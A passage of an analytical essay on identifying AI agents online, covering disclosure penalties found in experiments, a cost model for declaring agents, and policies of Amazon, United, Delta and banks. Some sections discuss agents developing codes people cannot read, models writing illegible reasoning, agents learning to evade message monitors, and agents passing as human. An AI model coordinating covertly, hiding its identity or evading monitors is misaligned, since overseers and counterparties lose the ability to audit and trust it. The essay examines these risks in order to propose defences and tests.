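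In that case the operator's logs may be the only direct evidence, and the victim has to wait for the operator to check them. OpenAI has announced a framework for investigating and publishing cases in which its models misbehave, along with reports on six cases from the previous six months. The framework covers training and testing as well as released products, which matters because a victim has no reason to suspect an agent that the public can't yet use. But victims still depend on the operator to notice the incident and choose to disclose it, and they may spend the time until then looking for a human intruder.

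### Conventions that people cannot read

Detection also assumes that people can read what agents exchange. In open environments, agents may develop their own ways of recognising and dealing with each other, and Reid and colleagues fear that people could lose the ability to follow them. This could happen without any intent to hide. Two agents might save time by settling on a short code, and others might copy it because it works. An auditor could then find a log full of strings whose meaning nobody recorded.

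Agents have already taken small steps in this direction. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment, the agents built a repository where outside agents could contact them. It had files for other software to read and rules for making contact, which the agents revised when something went wrong. The repository is public and people can still read it. Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which models playing repeated games developed simple signals of the kind that secret coordination would need. They say that nobody has yet observed agents reshaping their shared infrastructure at scale, so the concern is mostly theoretical.

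Single models already face some pressure towards unreadable records. The documentation for Anthropic's Fable 5 discusses a tendency, after training for performance, to produce reasoning that people can't follow. An agent that reasons this way may well write to other agents the same way.

The supplier could refuse any message that lacks a plain statement of who is asking, for whom and why. The agent might not give its real reason, but the clerk would have a claim to check. A program that rephrases messages before they reach another agent can remove many hidden signals, though not all. Reid and colleagues also advise developers not to use monitoring results in an agent's training, because an agent penalised for suspicious messages may learn to write ones that look innocent.

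A code that people can't read could replace the identity signals that they can check. If the clinic's agent and a seller's agent accept each other after exchanging eleven characters, the clerk can tell from the log that some check took place. The clerk can't tell whether it established who the seller was or only that both agents had learned the same code.

### Trials that would settle it

Reid and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers by inserting known errors into the work they check and counting how many they catch. The same method would work at all three levels. A company could start an unregistered agent on its own network and count the days until someone found it. Members of a shared system could test whether it still admits an agent whose credentials they have just withdrawn. A shop on the open web could test its detector on unfamiliar agents, including some built to imitate people,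 and on volunteers it knows to be human.

Each trial would have to report how many agents got past the checks and how many people the checks stopped, since a detector that flagged everybody would catch every agent. The volunteers should include people who use screen readers and password managers. Researchers would need to repeat the trial every few months, because both agents and detectors change. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one person in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 visits by different people, with none wrongly flagged.

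The experiment with credentials needs a version in which one agent is an impostor that tries to talk the other out of the check. Breach reports would be more useful if they gave the dates when the agent acted, when the victim noticed, and when the victim learned whose agent it was. With enough such reports, researchers could test whether victims found the operator sooner when the agent had signed its requests.

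## Whether agents that declare themselves are treated worse

When an operator declares its agent, others don't have to detect it. But if the declared agent then gets worse prices or slower answers, the operator has a reason to stop declaring it, and its customers have a reason to switch to a rival whose agent passes for a person. Researchers were measuring this penalty before today's language models existed.

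### Two experiments from 2019

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) found the largest penalty for disclosure in *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment on telephone sales. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

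The loss was smaller when customers had used AI before and when the disclosure came later in the call. Operators in the European Union can no longer delay disclosure, though, because the AI Act requires it by the first interaction. The 80% figure is probably a poor guide to the clinic's case, because a supplier that turns away an order loses a sale, while someone who hangs up on an unwanted caller gives up very little.

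*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated what people believed about their partner from how the partner behaved. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Some played a person and others a bot. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about which they were playing and told the rest the opposite.

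Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did, because they kept their partners cooperating while cooperation between pairs of humans declined. Declared bots got about 10 percentage points less cooperation than bots that passed as human, which removed this advantage. The gap appeared in the second round and lasted for the rest of the game. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

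The penalty also affected the bot's algorithm, which kept a running estimate of the payoff to expect. This estimate fell further when partners knew it was a bot, because they cheated more. A lower estimate makes the algorithm less likely to try for a deal that suits both sides.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked whether people might agree to let bots conceal themselves to get better results. They compared this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. A bot can't ask for permission during an interaction without revealing itself, so people would have to accept a general policy in advance. The researchers left open whether such a policy would be ethical.

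### The penalty with language models

Declared agents were still treated worse after chatbots improved. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five short games in which ChatGPT could make a decision for one of the two players, who still received the winnings. In a game about trust, 74% of participants trusted a human's decision and 62% trusted ChatGPT's. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49% when ChatGPT made the decision. Letting players set the AI's preferences to match their own did not reverse these drops.

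Each participant answered for both cases, which may have encouraged some to treat the two differently. More surprisingly, people who knew that their partner might have delegated, but couldn't tell whether this one had, treated the partner as well as they treated a known human. Players also delegated slightly more often when nobody would see it (41% of the time against 38%), as one would expect if people hide delegation to avoid a penalty.

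*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested how people treat opponents labelled as AI. Its 2,234 participants bargained online in groups of three over how to split 12 points, and at least two had to agree. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision and didn't know their own label. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled human. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

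Players labelled AI joined the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for other players. About 71% of the difference in what the two groups received came from labelled players getting smaller shares in the deals they did join. A rule requiring sites to admit declared agents would therefore leave most of that difference in place.

The researchers told some groups that the AI players acted independently, and others that a person might have delegated decisions to them. The gap was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second. These are too close to tell apart, though we can't quite rule out a modest effect. For the clinic, this suggests that announcing "I act for a person" is not enough. Naming a customer whom the supplier has served for years might work better, but the researchers did not test that.

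### When the penalty shrinks or reverses

Because people played every position, the participants labelled AI did not make up for the label by behaving better than the others. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, studied bots that did behave better. In each round, a participant could give 10 points to one of two candidates. The points tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many to give back. Bots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o returned about 19 points on average and humans about 12.

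When nobody could see who was a bot, participants chose bots and humans equally often and came to overestimate how generous the humans were. When icons marked the bots, participants avoided them at first, choosing humans in 59% of the first two rounds in which they gave points to anyone. In the last five rounds they chose humans only 42% of the time. The label had begun to help the bots because it let participants see that the generous behaviour came from bots. The evidence is modest. It comes from 15 groups, and chance alone would produce a preference that strong about once in 26 trials.

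Generosity may not be enough for a declared agent to get as much cooperation as a human. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 people for a prisoner's dilemma in which players could talk beforehand, and tested three kinds of openly declared agent. People cooperated less with selfish agents than with humans. They also cooperated less with agents that always cooperated, and some evidently took advantage of them. Only agents that weighed their own interest slightly above the common one, and occasionally broke a promise, got about as much cooperation as humans.

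An AI label seems to matter less when people can't link it to anyone's conduct. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, found no detectable effect of the label in groups where participants saw only the group's combined contributions. The participants responded to how the group behaved.

So counterparties still treat current agents that declare themselves worse when the agents behave no better than people, but this can change if counterparties have time to learn that the agents behave well. Learning this is easier in a laboratory, where every bot runs on the same model, than on the web. If the supplier's clerk sees only "AI", the clerk will judge the clinic's careful agent by what careless agents have done. An identifier that leads to the software company would let the clerk learn how that company's agents behave.

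### Hiring and code review

Field studies are larger than laboratory ones but less informative about disclosure. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than the human ones, though human recruiters still made the hiring decisions. The experiment compared AI and human interviewers without isolating the effect of disclosure, but it shows that dealing with an AI need not put people off a process they care about.

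Software projects offer many more cases, because agents now submit large numbers of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or turn down. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or reviews by other agents only, though some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code.

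It is unclear whether maintainers also accept such code less often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists studies that found lower acceptance rates for agents and others that found higher rates for Claude and Codex, although many of these studies used the same data. According to earlier work cited in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the outcome depends more on the reviewer and the project than on which agent wrote the code.

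None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the label, because agents and people submit different changes. Agents may be getting more questions about their code because the code warrants them. To find out, researchers would have to submit the same change under an agent's name and a person's name.

### How agents treat a party they know about

The clinic's agent may also meet a seller's agent, which could respond to the label in its own way. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six language models in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. They told each model that the other player was either a person or an AI, and asked it either to play for itself or to advise a person. They repeated each combination 50 times for sums from $10 to $10,000.

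The table shows how much more of the sum each model offered to a human than to an AI, in percentage points, computed from the regression coefficients that Araujo and Uhlig report. A negative number means the model offered more to the AI.

| Model | Playing for itself | Advising a person |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| Gemma 3 | −7.5 | −39.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | +10.7 | +2.8 |
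| Llama 3.2 (small) | +32.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (large) | −21.7 | +14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +15.0 | +0.6 |

A declared agent facing one of these models would usually do worse than an agent that passed for a person, but with Gemma it would do much better. The clinic couldn't know in advance which result to expect. These are small or older models that answered short prompts about imaginary money, and newer ones may behave differently. The direction of the effect also changed with the model's role, so it is risky to predict how an agent will act from a test in which it played for itself.

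The prompts mentioned only a person or "an artificial intelligence model", so the results can't show whether a model favours copies of itself or exploits a weaker model that it recognises. They do suggest how exploitation could work. The small Llama gave away 68% of the sum on average, while GPT-5 mini gave away 7.5%, so a seller who knew that the clinic's agent ran on the small Llama could let it make the first offer. The clinic could declare that its buyer is an agent without declaring which model it runs on. Naming the model could cost the clinic more, and an honest supplier has little need to know it.

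### When declaring pays

A small model, meant only as an illustration, can show how these penalties compare with the risk of being caught. Suppose an undeclared agent gains V if nobody notices it and loses L if the site catches it, which happens with probability p. On average it gets

(1 − p)V − pL.

A declared agent gets V − d, where d is the penalty for declaring. Declaring therefore pays when

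d < p(V + L).

With V = 100 and L = 50, the limit is 15 if the site catches 10% of undeclared agents and 60 if it catches 40%. If the site also gives declared agents a reward r, the limit becomes p(V + L) + r.

The next table expresses three penalties in these units. It treats the 18% loss in the bargaining experiment and the 80% fall in telephone sales as shares of V, which is a rough approximation. The third case is a site that refuses every declared agent, as Amazon does at the checkout under its terms. Each of the last three columns shows how much a site would have to change one remedy if it used no other, starting from p = 0.1 and L = 50.

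| Penalty d | Detection needed | Sanction L needed | Reward r needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (bargaining) | Above 12% | Above 80 | Above 3 |
| 80 (telephone sales) | Above 53% | Above 700 | Above 65 |
| 100 (refusal) | Above 67% | Above 900 | The site would have to stop refusing |

Raising sanctions is the weakest remedy while detection is poor. At p = 0.1, ten more units of sanction raise the limit by only one. Heavy sanctions may also fall on the wrong party. The software company decides whether its agent declares itself, but a supplier that catches an undeclared agent will probably suspend the clinic's account. An honest operator might also avoid a site where an accidental signature failure could bring a sanction of 700.

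Better detection is more effective, since each extra 10 percentage points raises the limit by 15, and it increases the effect of any sanction. But the site would have to watch its human customers more closely, and would wrongly flag some of them.

A reward for declaring works even if the site never catches an undeclared agent, but it has to be better than what a person gets, because an undeclared agent already gets that. Letting declared agents skip the CAPTCHA is worth little if undeclared agents can solve it. The supplier could offer declared agents a programming interface that takes a whole order at once, or hold prices for an hour while the agent checks with the clinic. It could also stop querying orders from declared agents with a good record.

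Cloudflare's product director, Bryan Becker, argues for rewarding agents that identify themselves: "We need to make sure these agents have more access." Otherwise, he told an audience in November 2026, users will turn to an agent that ignores the rules. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, its partner in the framework, have a related worry that consumers may prefer an unrestricted agent to a restricted one. Both companies sell tools for identifying agents or people, but the argument follows from the model, because a lower d for everyone else's agents doesn't help an operator whose customers can get V elsewhere.

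### Wanting disclosure and acting on it

People ask for disclosure and then use it against those who disclose. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes open-source projects that permit AI assistance but require contributors to declare it and take responsibility. Adopting such a policy is associated with more disclosure and more extensive review. The policy may not be the cause, since projects that receive many AI contributions may be more likely both to adopt one and to review closely. Still, a contributor who reads the policy can reasonably expect an honest declaration to bring more questions.

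Disclosure is often meant to prompt extra questions. A maintainer who learns that an agent wrote the code should probably check it differently, just as the supplier's clerk should look harder at an agent's request to change an address. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 98% of people who talked to an unlabeled chatbot already knew it was AI, so a label could tell them very little. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence. The people it was trying to persuade had good reason to want that reduction, even though the chatbot's operator would call it a penalty.

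The 18% gap in the bargaining experiment is harder to defend, because the players behind the labels were all human. The supplier could try to keep the useful reaction and prevent the unfair one by showing the label only where it affects risk. Its staff would not see the label when setting a price, but would see it when someone requested a new address. This would not help if the price depended on who was buying, for instance because agents return more goods.

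Surveys suggest that people are also wary of their own agents. In a November 2026 poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, 68% used an agent at least weekly for personal tasks, but half were uncomfortable letting one use their card details. 43% doubted they could tell whether an agent's request was legitimate. These people would presumably welcome a reliable signal, though the poll can't show how they would treat an agent that sent one.

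### Testing whether rewards can outweigh the penalty

Operators seem to see some value in being recognised. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries and receives around 50 applications a week. These figures can't show whether the rewards outweigh the penalty, because nobody knows how many operators considered applying and decided to stay hidden.

A large marketplace could test whether declared agents are treated worse by running the same agent, with the same instructions, under three conditions chosen at random: undeclared, declared, and declared with a reward such as a price hold. Only the researchers would know about the undeclared agents. They would compare what the agent paid, how long it waited and how often sellers refused it. The share of undeclared agents that the marketplace caught would be an estimate of p, the chance that an undeclared agent is caught.

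The trial should last for months and include sellers who deal with the same operator repeatedly, since the penalty reversed in one of the laboratory experiments only after several rounds. Some of the agents should be deliberately careless. If declared agents that behave well lose their penalty and careless ones keep it, sellers are responding to conduct, and an honest operator can remove the penalty by behaving well. If both keep it, the marketplace would have to compensate operators indefinitely for declaring their agents.

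Finally, the researchers should let real operators choose each month whether to declare their agents, and vary the reward for declaring between groups of operators. The smallest reward at which most operators keep declaring would measure the penalty better than their survey answers.

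## Who controls the registers and decides which agents may enter

An operator can collect a reward for declaring its agent only if the site admits the agent and, where the site relies on a register, the register lists it. Whoever decides on admission and listing gains power over operators and the people their agents serve, because a list that helps a supplier recognise an agent can also be used to track, rank or exclude it.

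### Who could keep a register

How much a registrar learns depends on how sites use the register. If the supplier's portal sends a query each time an agent arrives, the registrar learns that the clinic's agent visited the supplier at 14:05 on Wednesday. If the portal downloads the whole list every night, the registrar learns only that the supplier uses the register. The supplier's decision about the order would be much the same either way.

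| Keeper | Example | What the keeper could see | Whom it could shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government | The public register of A-corps that *How to Count AIs* proposes | The owner behind each key, and each visit if sites send live queries | Any owner, wherever the law makes credentials compulsory |
| An infrastructure firm | Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents | Agents' visits to every site whose traffic it carries | Operators it won't list, on sites that follow its directory |
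| An identity company | Tools for Humanity, with World ID | Who has enrolled, and in a badly designed scheme where they go | People it refuses to enrol |
| Nobody in particular, on a public ledger | The ERC-8004 registries | Everyone can read every entry | Nobody directly, though sites may refuse agents with bad entries |
| Nobody | Keys that operators publish on their own domains | Each operator sees which sites fetch its keys | Nobody directly, so each site decides for itself |

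The great advantage of a government register is that courts can review its decisions. It also need not publish the information it holds, as the American drone rules show. But a single order could remove an owner everywhere at once. A public ledger has no administrator who could remove an agent under political pressure, but that also leaves no one in that role to delete a malicious rating.

The cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine mentions it alongside drafts such as the OpenID Connect extension for agents, and the magazine's contributor thinks these drafts already contain the basic tools but lack adoption. The concept paper is not binding. Even a finished standard would specify what a credential looks like but not who gets one, so the supplier would still have to choose which issuers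 to trust.

In the autumn of 2026, several large American companies didn't wait for a standard or a register. Each wrote its own rules.

### Amazon and Muse

Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. It runs on a virtual machine (an isolated computer in Meta's cloud) with its own browser, and it can shop, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. On the night of 20 September, Amazon began showing Muse's users a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the terms they had accepted.

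Amazon gave three reasons for blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would enter its store, Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon had also asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

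Meta's account of how Muse handles passwords differs from Amazon's but doesn't quite contradict it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that shared credentials go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them, that a separate agent called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and that Muse asks the user before a purchase. Amazon objects to a third party holding the credentials at all, and by Meta's own description they sit on the machine that Meta provides.

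Meta and Amazon don't disagree about identity. Meta told users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". The agent uses a real Chromium browser, so Amazon's records show an ordinary customer session.

Giving a name would probably not have got Muse into the checkout, because Amazon can use an agent's name to exclude it in robots.txt. When Search Engine Journal fetched that file on 22 September, it disallowed 99 named agents from the entire site. Many of them collect training data rather than shop, but GoogleAgent-Shopping was also on the list. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for ChatGPT, the previous November.

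Muse had neither identified itself nor obtained Amazon's consent, and the lack of consent mattered more. Amazon and Meta do make deals with each other. According to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026), people have been able to buy Amazon products inside Facebook and Instagram since 2023, and Meta signed a multibillion-dollar agreement in April to use Amazon's chips.

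Amazon's Buy for Me feature, a shopping agent that buys from other brands' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But Amazon says the delivery apps and travel agencies it compared with Muse need an opt-in. Amazon gives itself the easier rule, because a shop that does nothing receives the agent under an opt-out but not under an opt-in.

### United and Delta

United Airlines went further on 11 November and banned outside agents from searching for, booking or managing flights on its site and in its app. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the new terms cover any software that acts with full or partial autonomy, even if a person approves each step, and require written permission in advance. Travel agencies also need permission to use outside agents for United bookings. The airline lets search engines index its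 public pages and exempts assistive technology, which answers one of the worries in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief.

United cited the risks of shared logins, unintended purchases and lost air miles. It also said that check-in requires a person to confirm that the bags hold no banned items, so an agent that ticks the box might break federal rules. That is a good reason to have the passenger answer that one question, but a weak reason to stop an agent from comparing fares beforehand.

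In November, United had approved no outside agent, so an assistant with a signed name and the passenger's permission would still have been refused. Infobae's *Aerolínea estadounidense prohibió que los asistentes de IA reserven vuelos* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that United's systems can already tell whether a person, an agency or an automated assistant made a booking. United has not explained how. It says that it wants standard integrations with protections for privacy, security and liability, so such credentials might help later. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave another motive when he said that he didn't want "another middleman".

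By contrast, news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung* reports that Delta Air Lines told American media it supports certain interactions with assistants that can authenticate themselves, and that passengers remain responsible for what an assistant books. In a Bloomberg interview summarised in Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*, chief executive Ed Bastian said that Delta could identify agents and first wanted to learn what they were doing. He also said, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa’s agent is." Delta apparently bases its decisions mainly on the passenger's account and what she is likely to want.

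Delta's position isn't entirely clear. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) lists it among the companies that have blocked agents. Both descriptions could be right if Delta blocks agents that don't authenticate, but it may have changed its policy. Neither airline has much at stake yet, since both report few visits from agents.

### The banks' middle course

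The same article describes decisions by four banking companies in October. JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup refuse to let outside agents use customers' logins to act in customers' accounts. These three still allow customers to share read-only data, such as balances, through approved connections. Wells Fargo chose not to block agents. Its new terms treat every transaction by a customer's agent as one the customer authorised, and let the bank end an agent's access at any time.

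An agent that logs in with a customer's password is as hard to tell from the customer as the clinic's agent is from the employee. A separate, limited connection would let the bank tell them apart. At JPMorgan, Schwab and Citigroup, such a connection lets an agent view accounts but, for now, not make payments.

| Company | What outside agents lacked | Would supplying it have won entry? |
|---|---|---|
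| Amazon (Muse) | A name, notice and Amazon's consent | A name alone, probably not |
| United | Written permission | Yes, but United had granted none |
| Delta | Authentication | For some tasks |
| JPMorgan, Schwab, Citigroup | A connection separate from the customer's login | For reading data, not for moving money |
| Wells Fargo | Nothing the bank insists on | The agent may enter at the customer's risk |

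### When records of agents are records of people

The privacy objection is that an agent's identifier can expose its user's private life. Suppose a woman's agent collects her prescriptions, looks for a divorce lawyer, books a hotel near a clinic in another state and renews her subscription to a political magazine. If it presents the same identifier each time, anyone who can combine the records can trace her activities over the month without first knowing her name, which a single delivery to her home would reveal.

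An agent identifier that works everywhere would link the traces an agent leaves on different websites. That would make it useful against a spamming agent, but it would make a woman using an agent to look for a lawyer just as easy to follow. People already leave traces on websites, but those traces are scattered over different accounts, and she can also pay cash, ask a friend to telephone or visit a site without logging in.

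The researchers who proposed identifiers saw this danger, and *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses how its measures could affect privacy and the concentration of power. The ranking of customers that *IDs for AI Systems* warned about could arise without malice. A supplier that declines customers whose agents return too many goods is making a sensible commercial decision. But if every shop consulted the same record, someone with an error-prone agent might be unable to buy from any of them.

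The strongest form of the objection is that such a system could become an instrument of mass control. This requires only three steps that people already propose for good reasons: the law makes agents carry credentials, businesses must refuse agents without them, and one body can cancel a credential. If most people book, bank and apply for jobs through agents, whoever controls that body could make ordinary life very difficult for a dissident without charging her with anything. A government that promised never to do this could lose an election to a party that had made no such promise.

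Even an honestly run register would concentrate the harm from mistakes. Suppose a million people each use an agent at 40 sites, and one decision in 2,000 is a wrongful refusal. If one register decides for all the sites, 500 people lose access to all 40 and have nowhere else to go. If each site decides independently, the number of wrongful refusals is the same, but they are spread across about 20,000 people, nearly all of whom lose only one site.

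### Disclosing only what the stakes require

The best reply is that a counterparty rarely needs a universal identifier. The supplier can let any agent read its catalogue and ask for more only when an order could do damage. Poppy, short for Personal Agent Protocol, applies this idea to personal agents. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing it, and The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes how a visit would work:

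1. The agent goes to a company's website and finds out what the company offers and how to reach it.
2. It begins as a guest, which may be enough to ask whether a kettle is in stock or how returns work.
3. If the task needs an account, the customer signs in on the company's page or uses a login that she has already set up with the agent.
4. She chooses read-only or write access. The company sets its own limits on what agents may do.

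The Poppy protocol has agents identify themselves to businesses, and OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined as design partners, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. When the developers announced their plans, they had not yet published version 0.1, and finer permissions were only a possible addition. An agent acting as a guest doesn't have to name its customer, so a business can identify the agent without identifying the customer.

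If a site needs to recognise someone again, the separate pseudonyms of personhood credentials would let it do so without linking her records. The levels in the Trusted Agent Delegation framework are another way to vary how much is disclosed.

If agents don't identify themselves honestly, a site that wants to find them has to watch how all its customers behave. Hiding agents may therefore reduce people's privacy more than a modest label would.

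Grading identity checks by risk works only if someone restrains the party that sets the grades. United's terms treat searching for fares and buying a ticket alike. A shop could call every visit high-risk and ask for a government ID, and a customer with nowhere else to shop would comply. Grading also does nothing to restrain the agent's operator, whose machines handle a user's prescriptions and search for a lawyer regardless of what the sites learn. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems, but it also tells users in its engineering account that how they use Muse can influence the ads they see.

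### Whether gatekeepers protect customers or themselves

Companies that refuse agents have commercial as well as safety reasons. Amazon sells advertisements to people who browse. In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the analyst Henry Harteveldt points out that airlines pay for every flight search. He thinks United fears an intermediary even more powerful than Google or the online travel agencies.

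Banks have a financial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warns that agents could move money from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. One estimate in National Law Review puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Customers would receive much of that money, so a rule that stops agents from moving deposits protects the bank's income at the customers' expense, even if it also stops some thieves.

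Banks would worry about safety even if they had no interest in cheap deposits, because a prompt injection could make an agent empty an account. But their mixed motives make them poor judges of how much safety is enough, particularly as several are building agent tools of their own.

The opposite danger is that the agents' operators become the gatekeepers. Meta's Muse was the most popular free app in Apple's American store a week after its launch. If most people shopped through two or three such agents, a shop that Muse ignored could lose its customers, just as a small seller can when Amazon removes it. A site that can refuse an agent has some bargaining power. Shopify and Walmart have decided to work with Muse, so Amazon's refusal hasn't kept Muse out of online shopping.

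Small developers have little to bargain with on either side. Unlike Meta, a company with four employees can't call Amazon and expect an answer. A contributor to Infosecurity Magazine observes that when each platform makes its own rules, every developer has to build a separate arrangement for each one. With 300 developers and 1,000 sites, that could mean 300,000 arrangements, against 1,300 implementations of a shared protocol. A shared protocol would therefore help small developers a good deal, although sites could still refuse their agents.

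People who run an open model at home are even worse off. United reserves the right to block any agent, even one the customer runs herself, so someone who writes a program to check fares from her own laptop would need the airline's written permission. She could publish a key on her own domain and sign every request, but no site would recognize the key. The 2024 proposal for IDs already raised the problem of people who have no operator to issue one. Guest access would give her much of what she needs, and a credential that proves she is a person could cover some of the rest, if sites accepted it from software they hadn't approved.

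Large sites can also exclude agents much more easily than small ones. Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, according to research reported by PYMNTS. A small shop that wants to keep agents out may be unable to.

### Rules that could be tested

American banking already has a partial model for a right of entry. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, required banks to share account data, free of charge and through interfaces built for software, with third parties the customer had authorised. Bank trade groups sued the same day, a court stopped enforcement, and the first deadline passed in April 2026 without effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal for review in August. It has to decide who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge. Those decisions could determine whether an agent with limited,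 revocable permission has any right to access the data.

A rule could require a site that refuses an agent to say which feature was missing and to admit the agent once it supplies that feature, with exceptions for stated risks. Researchers could test such a rule by sending the same agent, with the same signatures and limits, under the names of a large company, a small one and a private person. If the site admitted only the large company's agent, its stated reason for refusing the others would be hard to believe. Because a large company can pay compensation that a private person can't, researchers might need to add a deposit or insurance to make the three cases comparable.

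Registers should test how quickly their appeals work. A register's managers could let researchers insert some false complaints about volunteers' agents, then measure how long the volunteers take to find out, how long the correction takes, and how many sites still refuse the agents a week later. Speed matters because United's contract provides for cancelling bookings made by agents without notice, so a passenger might learn of a mistaken detection at the airport.

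To test portability, an operator would move its agent's record from one register to another and count the sites that still recognised the agent. Complaints should move with the record, or operators would use the transfer to escape them. A second team could try to match the volunteers' records across sites and registers. If it could use agent identifiers to reconstruct what the volunteers did that month, the graded system would have failed on privacy, even if its appeals were fair.
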